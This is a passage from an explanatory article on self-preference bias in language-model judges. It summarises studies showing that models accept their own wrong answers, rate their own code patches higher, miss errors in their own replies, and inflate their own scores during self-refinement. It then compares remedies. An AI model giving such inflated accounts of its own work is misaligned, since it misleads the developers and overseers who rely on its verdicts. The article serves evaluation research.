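| Precision (share of accepted answers that are right) | 92.7% | 86.4% |
| Gain over the unfiltered 80% | 12.7 points | 6.4 points |

The model now misses twice as many of its own mistakes, but its verification accuracy falls by only six points because it made few mistakes. The gain from filtering halves. This gain is the most useful figure in the table for someone who wants to use only the accepted answers.

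Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this measure "verifier gain". It predicts how much rejection sampling helps, where a model keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. They tested the prediction on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain correlated with the measured improvement, and the correlation was stronger after ten attempts than after three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

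Verifier gain has a ceiling of its own, however, which is easier to see in this form:

gain = a·(1 − a)·(T − F) / (a·T + (1 − a)·F)

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. It also depends on the solver's accuracy, a, because a solver that is nearly always right leaves little room for improvement. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.30, the same verifier yields a gain of 26 points if half the answers are right and only 3.4 points if 95% are.

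### Self-verification compared with checking by other models

Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain when models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine tests that included logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics and factual questions. Each verifier reasoned step by step before deciding whether "a student's answer" was correct. The prompt didn't tell the model when the answer was its own, so the results don't measure the effect of stated authorship.

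Among the 21 post-trained models, self-verification produced the smallest gains, and checking answers from other model families produced the largest. More accurate solvers did not gain more from self-verification than weaker ones. They accepted a larger share of both their own wrong answers and those from their family, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

Self-preference that grows with ability could produce this pattern, but part of the difference in gain would appear even if the verifier treated every author alike. When a strong model checks itself, a is high, which leaves little room for improvement. When it checks other families, its gain is an average over many solvers, including much weaker ones with more room to improve.

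The share of wrong answers accepted has no such ceiling, but it has the problem with question difficulty that Roytburg and colleagues describe. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, where any verifier may miss the error, while a weak model also fails on easy ones, where a strong verifier will catch it. Matched proxies would make the comparison fairer.

Lu and colleagues consider another explanation. Reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, so the mistakes that remain are mistakes they already missed once. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which also gained more from self-verification. This fits the explanation well, but the word "wait" doesn't prove that a model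 checked anything, and the four families differ in many other ways.

The explanation may also reconcile the result with earlier work by Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification gains grew with pre-training compute. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models.

They also tested whether verifiers favour solutions like their own. For 12 of the models, they converted every solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled theirs, even when the two models came from different families. The pattern also held when they measured similarity by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, after adjusting for text that every verifier rated as probable. This partly supports the familiarity explanation,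 but difficulty could produce the same pattern, because two strong models probably write similar solutions and a strong solver's mistakes are harder to catch.

Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs are also closely related, because the four models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models further trained on DeepSeek's outputs. If models judge outputs from related models leniently, an unrelated verifier may have a larger advantage than the study found.

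Logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics also produced larger gains than factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A model that has learned a false claim will probably state it and then approve it, even without a preference for its own writing. A low self-verification score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence of bias.

### The same code as a stranger's work and as the model's own

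A verifier's rating can also depend on where an answer appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. They chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve and used the official tests to determine whether each patch worked.

The models then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely each patch was to be correct. They did this in three formats. In the fresh-context format, a new conversation began with the patch in the user's message. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

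Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ratings give 0.5.

| How the patch appeared | AUROC |
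| --- | --- |
| In a fresh context | 0.99 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 |
| As the model's earlier reply | 0.92 |

The model therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with 11 or 8 in 100 when it had written the patch in the same conversation.

The AUROC suits this question because it doesn't depend on how many patches work. General leniency doesn't affect it either, since adding one point to every rating leaves the order unchanged. A lower AUROC means the ratings rose unevenly, and Khullar and colleagues found that they rose more for failing patches. The scale may explain some of this, because a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point.

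To check whether the format alone was responsible, the researchers also had a model rate another model's patches in the same formats. The AUROC stayed at 0.99. But the chart of these results shows GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so the two conditions used different judges, and Claude may be less sensitive to the format. The paper's text instead names Claude as the judge for the whole comparison.

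Better evidence comes from an experiment in which many models rated their own and one another's patches. Each judge rated the same patch in the previous-turn format and in a fresh context, and comparing the two ratings reduces the effect of differences between judges. The previous-turn format raised ratings most when the judge had written the patch itself. This supports the idea of self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same item differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own work.

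Telling a model that it wrote the code had much less effect. In a related test, changing the stated author typically moved average ratings by no more than half a point. Removing a sentence such as "you wrote this" therefore doesn't make a test neutral if the answer is still in the model's own turn.

### Mistakes in the model's own reply

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) similarly moved an error between the user's message and the model's reply, but measured whether the model corrected it. In the simplest test, the error was the answer 3 to the question "What is 1 + 1?" Tsui either put this answer in the user's message and let the model reply, or inserted it into the model's reply and let the model continue from there.

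The averages below show how often 14 open models without extended reasoning reached the right final answer. Many of these models now have successors.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School mathematics with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder mathematics with another model's real error | 62.0% | 20.0% |

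Tsui compares how often models correct errors in their own output with how often they correct the same errors in the user's message. The "self-correction blind spot" is one minus the first rate divided by the second. For school mathematics, the average rates give 1 − 0.183/0.881, or about 79%. Across all models and tests, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models corrected many of the same errors in the user's message.

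But the gap doesn't show that the models judged the error leniently. A model has to respond to a user's message, so it has a reason to examine it. An inserted reply may already look finished, so the model can stop there. Adding "Wait" after the error raised accuracy on school mathematics from 18.3% to 79.6%, so the models had often not checked the error, rather than checking and approving it. A self-verification test avoids much of this problem because the model has to give a verdict.

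Tsui also found that the model's internal state contributes to the gap between correcting errors in its own reply and correcting errors in the user's message. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between these two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had no effect. The difference in activations may reflect where the error appears in the conversation rather than who wrote it, and Tsui limits the claim to "conversational role".

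The models' own mistakes are much harder for them to correct than the inserted errors. When their own uncorrected errors appeared in a user's message, three small models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Some of these corrections may be luck, because Tsui selected errors the model had left uncorrected the first time, and a second attempt of any kind would probably fix a few. Moving an answer to a fresh context removes a distortion from the test, but a small model will still miss most of its real mistakes.

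Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. Qwen3-14B recovered from errors in its own reply 11.7% of the time with its thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on. The self-attribution results for GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, may differ because Tsui inserted errors that the model had not made, while GPT-5 rated patches it had written. A reasoning model may readily correct an error that doesn't fit its reasoning and still approve one that does.

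### Scores that rise without better answers

The same measurement problem appears in self-refinement, where a model's scores for its own drafts are used as evidence that revision works. In their paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in six now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and an early Gemini. The models translated sentences, wrote texts containing required words, and solved math problems. They then criticized and revised their work for up to ten rounds.

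Translation scores ranged from −25 to 0, with points deducted for each error. One graduate student scored samples of 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. The gap between the model's scores and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

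For example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as saying that healthy rats had developed diabetes. It kept this mistake through two revisions and changed mainly the style, such as replacing "he added" with "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4's own scores were −11, −10 and 0.

Xu and colleagues conclude that self-refinement amplifies the bias, but their procedure kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher mark than the previous draft. If a model's marks vary at random between equally good drafts, this rule will keep the drafts that happened to get generous marks. The gap between the marks and the drafts' actual quality will then grow even if the model has no preference for its own work. Running the same procedure on another model's drafts would show how much of the growth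 comes from the rule. The results are still good evidence that a model's own marks can't show whether its revisions helped. The first and last drafts should be scored against an answer key or by independent graders.

### A procedure for reporting self-verification

The following procedure separates checking ability from leniency as far as current methods allow. It requires questions with an answer key or another reliable source of ground truth.

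1. Collect several answers to each question from the model under test and from other models, and use the ground truth to mark each one right or wrong.
2. Show each answer in a fresh context, inside the user's message and without an author. Report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, with the number of answers behind each. For pairwise tests, report L, H, p and the share of ties.
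3. Repeat the test with matched proxies, if possible ones that give the same wrong answer.
4. Have the model choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question when it wrote both.
5. If the finished product will check answers in the conversation where it wrote them, test that format as well and report it as a separate result.

A report on single answers might then look like this, with invented figures:

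| Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 95% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Matched answers by other models | 93% | 50% | 71.5% |

Here, at most about 10 of the 60 points arise because the answers are the model's own. The rest come from the model's difficulty with the questions or its general leniency.

Measuring these differences precisely requires many wrong answers. With 20 of them, an acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ±21 points. With 200, the margin is about ±7 points, but a model that is right 80% of the time needs 1,000 questions to make that many mistakes. It usually takes less work to collect enough wrong answers by using harder questions than by adding more.

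In the fourth step, the model compares two of its own answers, one right and one wrong, instead of choosing between its own answer and a rival's. In the formula behind the DBG score, a judge adds a bonus b to its own answer. When the judge wrote both answers, the bonuses cancel, and the result depends only on how well it can see the difference in quality. Because each pair contains exactly one right answer, p has no effect either, and guessing gives 50%. Comparing this result with its result on pairs written entirely by another model, on the same questions, shows whether the model is worse at checking its own kind of work.

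These pairs exist only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they leave out the mistakes it makes every time. Pairing also doesn't remove the model's bias toward answers it already believes. A model that gives the same wrong answer in nine of ten attempts will probably prefer it to the right answer from the tenth. Researchers should therefore group the pairs by how often the model solved the question, because a good average may come entirely from questions it nearly always gets right.

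## Reducing the bias in practice

The simplest way to avoid self-preference is to stop models from judging their own answers. Where that isn't possible, developers can change how the judge reaches its verdict or, if they have the model's weights, change its internal activations. They can also disguise who wrote an answer, but small rewordings did not prevent most harmful picks.

A remedy can lower the harmful rate, H, by making the judge better at hard questions or by making it favour its own outputs less. Researchers can separate these two effects with matched proxies, but few studies of remedies have done so.

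### Using another model as the judge

A judge with no answer of its own in the comparison may still favour answers from related models. Developers should therefore check what a model was built from as well as who released it. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, built its image-and-text model Molmo-7B-D on a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The new judge also has to be competent. Switching from a strong judge that favours itself to a weaker, unrelated one that makes more random mistakes often makes a leaderboard more accurate. Random mistakes pull all win rates towards 50% but mostly keep the models in the right order, and with 1,000 questions the margin of error is only about ±3 points. A bias of 11 points stays the same however many questions there are. The switch is less useful for checking single answers, because each random mistake means accepting a wrong answer or rejecting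 a right one.

If a model must judge comparisons that include its own outputs, developers can choose one with little measured bias. In the equal-quality test by Yang and colleagues, three of the 20 judges (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) passed the competence check and had a self-preference within 0.08 of zero. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the same series as DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored +0.226. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the test periodically.

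Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend using a judge that is good at the task. Such a judge makes fewer mistakes that it could favour, so it can help even if H rises. If a judge's own answer is right in 70% of disagreements and H is 0.60, it picks its own wrong answer in 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%, of all disagreements. For a stronger judge that is right in 90% of disagreements and has an H of 0.80, the figure is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The stronger judge distorts a leaderboard less, but it detects a smaller share of its own mistakes.

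### Using a panel

Combining votes or marks from a panel of judges dilutes each judge's bias toward its own answers. Suppose five models mark every answer, and each adds half a point to its own answers. When the five marks are averaged, each model's answers gain only 0.1 points. Since all five gain the same amount, comparisons among them are unaffected, but a model outside the panel is still marked 0.1 points too low relative to them.

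Averaging doesn't remove preferences that the judges share. If one judge adds 0.5 points to its own answer and the other four each add 0.2 because of the answer's style, the average score rises by (0.5 + 4 × 0.2)/5, or 0.26 points. Adding more judges with the same 0.2-point bias can't bring the gain below 0.2.

Majority votes have the same weakness. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than a single judge. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by this measure, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. Judges on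 a panel of the strongest available models may therefore not be fully independent.

### A panel of image-and-text judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) tested panels on image captions. Twelve models that can read both images and text each wrote one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without.

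The researchers first adjusted for each judge's strictness and the spread of its marks. They then measured how many standard deviations each judge's mark for each model's captions was above or below the average of all 12 judges. A judge's self-preference score is this difference for its own captions. All 12 scores were positive, with and without references.

With 12 judges, the score can't exceed about 3.3. It measures how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds, so a small bonus can produce a high score if the others agree closely.

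The researchers then combined the judges' scores, using weights fitted to human ratings from the Nebula dataset. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, as they added models one at a time. Higher figures mean closer agreement with the human ratings.

| Judge or panel | Self-preference score | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
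| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Adding Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

The panel of two was more biased than GPT-4o alone, probably because InternVL had the highest self-preference of all 12 judges, at 3.03. Adding a sixth model raised the score again, so the choice of members matters more than their number.

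Koyama and colleagues focus on the panel of five because its score, 0.15, is closest to zero. They chose it after seeing the scores, so that figure may be slightly optimistic. Its agreement with people was also 2.5 points lower than GPT-4o's on Flickr8k-Expert, which was not used to fit the weights. The panel of three looks like a better compromise because it had less than half of GPT-4o's self-preference and agreed with people slightly more on both datasets.

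The panel of five was also less biased toward most of its members than they were toward themselves. The bias score for InternVL's captions fell from 3.03 when InternVL judged them to 0.34 when the panel did, and DeepSeek-VL2's fell from 2.00 to 0.67. LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 1.83 to −0.90, which means the panel underrated its captions. Because a fitted panel can overcorrect, developers should check the result for each member as well as the overall score.

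The study doesn't control for difficulty. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture, mistaking wood for beehives and mentioning a beekeeper who wasn't there. Gemini gave this caption full marks, while most of the other judges marked it below their own averages. Gemini may have favoured its own caption, or it may have misread the picture twice. A panel helps in both cases, as long as the other members don't misread the picture in the same way.

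Panels also cost more, since every answer needs a mark from every member. Developers sometimes save money, and remove self-preference directly, by leaving out each judge's marks for its own answers. This can introduce an error if the judges differ in strictness. Suppose four judges give an average of 8 and a fifth gives an average of 6. Answers from models outside the panel then average 7.6, but the strict judge's own answers average 8.0 because its low marks are left out. Adjusting every judge's marks to the same average first avoids this error.

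### Asking the judge to reason first

Reasoning before the verdict gives a judge a chance to work through the problem again and notice a mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this with five judges. The judges gave an immediate verdict, wrote a short explanation first, or reasoned at length. On mathematics, the short explanations averaged about 100 to 240 tokens and the long ones about 800 to 1,500. These are the harmful rates, averaged over the five judges:

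| Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU (factual questions) | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The drop from no reasoning to short reasoning is the better evidence, because the same models judged the same answers. The drop varied a lot between judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate fell from 57% to 19%, but Qwen2.5-32B's fell only from 71% to 56%.

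To test long reasoning, the researchers used different judges, which were versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its R1 reasoning model. These judges wrote their own answers, so they got different questions wrong. The lower rates may come from the longer reasoning, the extra training or the change of questions. A cleaner test would vary only the reasoning length, using one model and a fixed set of its answers.

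The researchers reported only the harmful rate (H) for this experiment. A judge that reasons may declare more ties, which lowers H even if the judge doesn't pick the right answer more often. It might also become less likely to pick its own answers, even when they are right. A full test would therefore also report L and the share of ties.

### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Roytburg and colleagues also asked judges to reason step by step, but they compared the results with matched proxies. Reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others. Qwen models tended to show more self-preference with reasoning, and so did the judges overall on MMLU. Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias in ratings of code patches.

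These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The table uses invented figures to show how reasoning could lower the harmful rate without reducing favouritism.

| | Own wrong answer picked | Matched proxy picked | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| With reasoning | 40% | 28% | 12 points |

Here reasoning makes the judge better at answering the questions, so it picks fewer wrong answers, whoever wrote them. H falls by a third, but the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answers rises slightly.

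Reasoning can also increase the excess by making verdicts firmer. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 55% chance of being better and the proxy a 45% chance, an excess of 10 points. If reasoning moves these probabilities to 90% and 10%, the excess grows to 80 points, even though the judge still leans the same way. This could explain some of the increases in studies that average probabilities.

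How much reasoning helps also depends on the type of question. Reasoning can expose an arithmetic error, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, so on a factual question the judge may only produce a longer argument for its original answer. This would fit both the small drop in harmful rates on MMLU and the rise that Roytburg and colleagues found there.

When two answers are equally good, there is no mistake to find. Yang and colleagues asked four judges with a strong self-preference to explain their reasoning before choosing between such answers, and this sometimes raised the bias slightly. They also compared two versions of Qwen3-235B. The version with built-in reasoning had a self-preference of +0.124 and the ordinary one +0.090, but this comparison is less informative because the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error.

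Self-attribution bias comes from how the conversation presents the patch. More reasoning doesn't change that presentation, so moving the patch to a fresh context is a more direct remedy.

Reasoning is therefore worth using on mathematics and code, where it can make the judge more accurate, but it doesn't reliably remove favouritism.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

When a judge gives only an overall verdict, one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, can influence its view of everything else. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by asking the judge to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, and report that it reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. The judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

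Much of the improvement comes from one judge, LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges improved by only about 19% on average if 31.5% is the average of the four reductions, or by about 10% if it is the fall in the judges' average self-preference. That is a drop of roughly 0.02 to 0.035 per judge, compared with a typical standard error of about 0.022 for one judge. Yang and colleagues call the reduction significant for all four, but the result for LongCat is much stronger than the rest.

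It is also unclear whether the judges split the judgement into five comparisons. The paper describes a majority vote over the five, but under the printed prompt the judge has to make a final decision "based on overall quality" and can output only one letter, so there are no separate verdicts to count. The improvement may have come from reminding the judge of the criteria, or just from changing the prompt.

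A stricter version would have the judge write down all five choices and a program count them. Even then, a judge biased toward its own style might pick its own answer on all five criteria, and the majority vote would not remove the bias.

All four judges favoured themselves before the change, so the test doesn't show how the prompt affects judges that underrate their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the prompt makes every judge less favourable to itself, it would worsen Sonnet's bias against itself. The equal-quality pairs limit the effect of quality differences, but the study didn't use matched proxies or rule out a preference for familiar style.

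### Using a detailed rubric

A rubric replaces broad criteria with specific requirements. Scoring then relies less on the judge's taste, but the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each requirement. Pombal and colleagues found strong self-preference in GPT-5 even when each requirement was a unit test, and difficulty explained only part of it. The models in Alexander's study also marked their own projects generously despite a detailed rubric.

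Rubrics are most useful when they take some decisions away from the judge. If a program can run the code, count the words or check a number against its source, the judge's preferences don't affect that item. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that even a persuasive essay contains factual claims that can be checked. Developers could check those against an independent source and leave only the style and argument to a model.

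### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge an independent point of comparison, but the evidence from image captions is mixed. When Koyama and colleagues added human-written captions as references, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 1.08 to 0.55 and DeepSeek-VL2's from 2.00 to 1.33. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 1.84 to 2.64 and Molmo-7B-D's from 0.86 to 2.62.

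Some of these changes may come from how the score is calculated. If references make the other judges agree more closely, a judge that adds the same bonus as before will stand out more. One unusual judge can also distort the scores. With references, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 0.49, but it scored 0.93 when the researchers left out LLaVA-1.5, which had given Qwen's captions very low marks. A developer who adds references should measure the effect on the marks themselves, using their own task.

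### Changing the model's activations

*Breaking the Mirror* tried to reduce self-preference by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, as Ackerman and Panickssery did for self-recognition. It separated cases where the judge was justified in preferring its own answer from those where it wasn't, and built steering directions to reduce the unjustified preference.

Steering reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, far more than changing the prompt or retraining the judge on examples of better choices. But its effects were unstable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer, and when it agreed with unbiased judges. Steering could therefore lower H while damaging correct verdicts, so the 97% reduction alone doesn't show that the judge became fairer.

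The later work by Roytburg and colleagues raises the further concern that a remedy may target the wrong cause. In the running example, the judge picked its own wrong answer 18 times and would have picked a matched proxy 15 times. A steering direction built from all 18 cases might mostly capture how the judge behaves on hard questions and have little to do with authorship. A better approach would be to build the direction from cases where the judge picks its own wrong answer but rejects the proxy, and then check both L and the excess on new questions.

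Steering also requires access to the model's activations. Developers who use a closed model through an online service usually don't have that access, so steering is mainly an option for people using open models and for the companies that train closed ones.

### Tests by AI developers

Anthropic has published several tests of whether its models favour themselves. One is the evaluation in the Mythos Preview system card. Another uses *Bloom*, an open-source tool Anthropic released in December 2025, which uses language models to write test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, run them and score the results. "Self-preferential bias" was among the first behaviours Anthropic tested with it. In those scenarios, a model has to choose among options that include itself.

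Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned more. The bias fell because the model more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly between the options. Declining is sensible for an assistant, but a benchmark or training process still needs a verdict. Tests should count refusals separately, because otherwise a model that declines to judge looks the same as one that judges fairly.

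OpenAI instead compared its *GDPval* grader with human experts. Neither company's test replaces a check on the developer's own task. *Bloom* tests decisions about models as well as judgements of text, and *GDPval* doesn't use matched proxies.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model as judge | Removes preference for the judge's own answers by design | The new judge may be less competent or favour related models |
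| Panel of judges | Koyama and colleagues cut the self-preference score from 1.08 to 0.45 with three models, without a control for difficulty | Shared mistakes and preferences remain, and costs rise |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Chen, Wei and colleagues found lower harmful rates, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with matched proxies | The judge may become more accurate without becoming fairer |
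| Separate criteria | Yang and colleagues report a 31.5% average reduction in four judges, without matched proxies | One judge accounts for much of the gain, and the prompt may not split the judgement |
| Detailed rubric | Pombal and colleagues still found a strong bias in GPT-5 after sorting by difficulty | Specific requirements can make biased verdicts look objective |
| Steering | *Breaking the Mirror* reports up to 97% less unjustified self-preference, without matched proxies | The judge may reject its own right answers |
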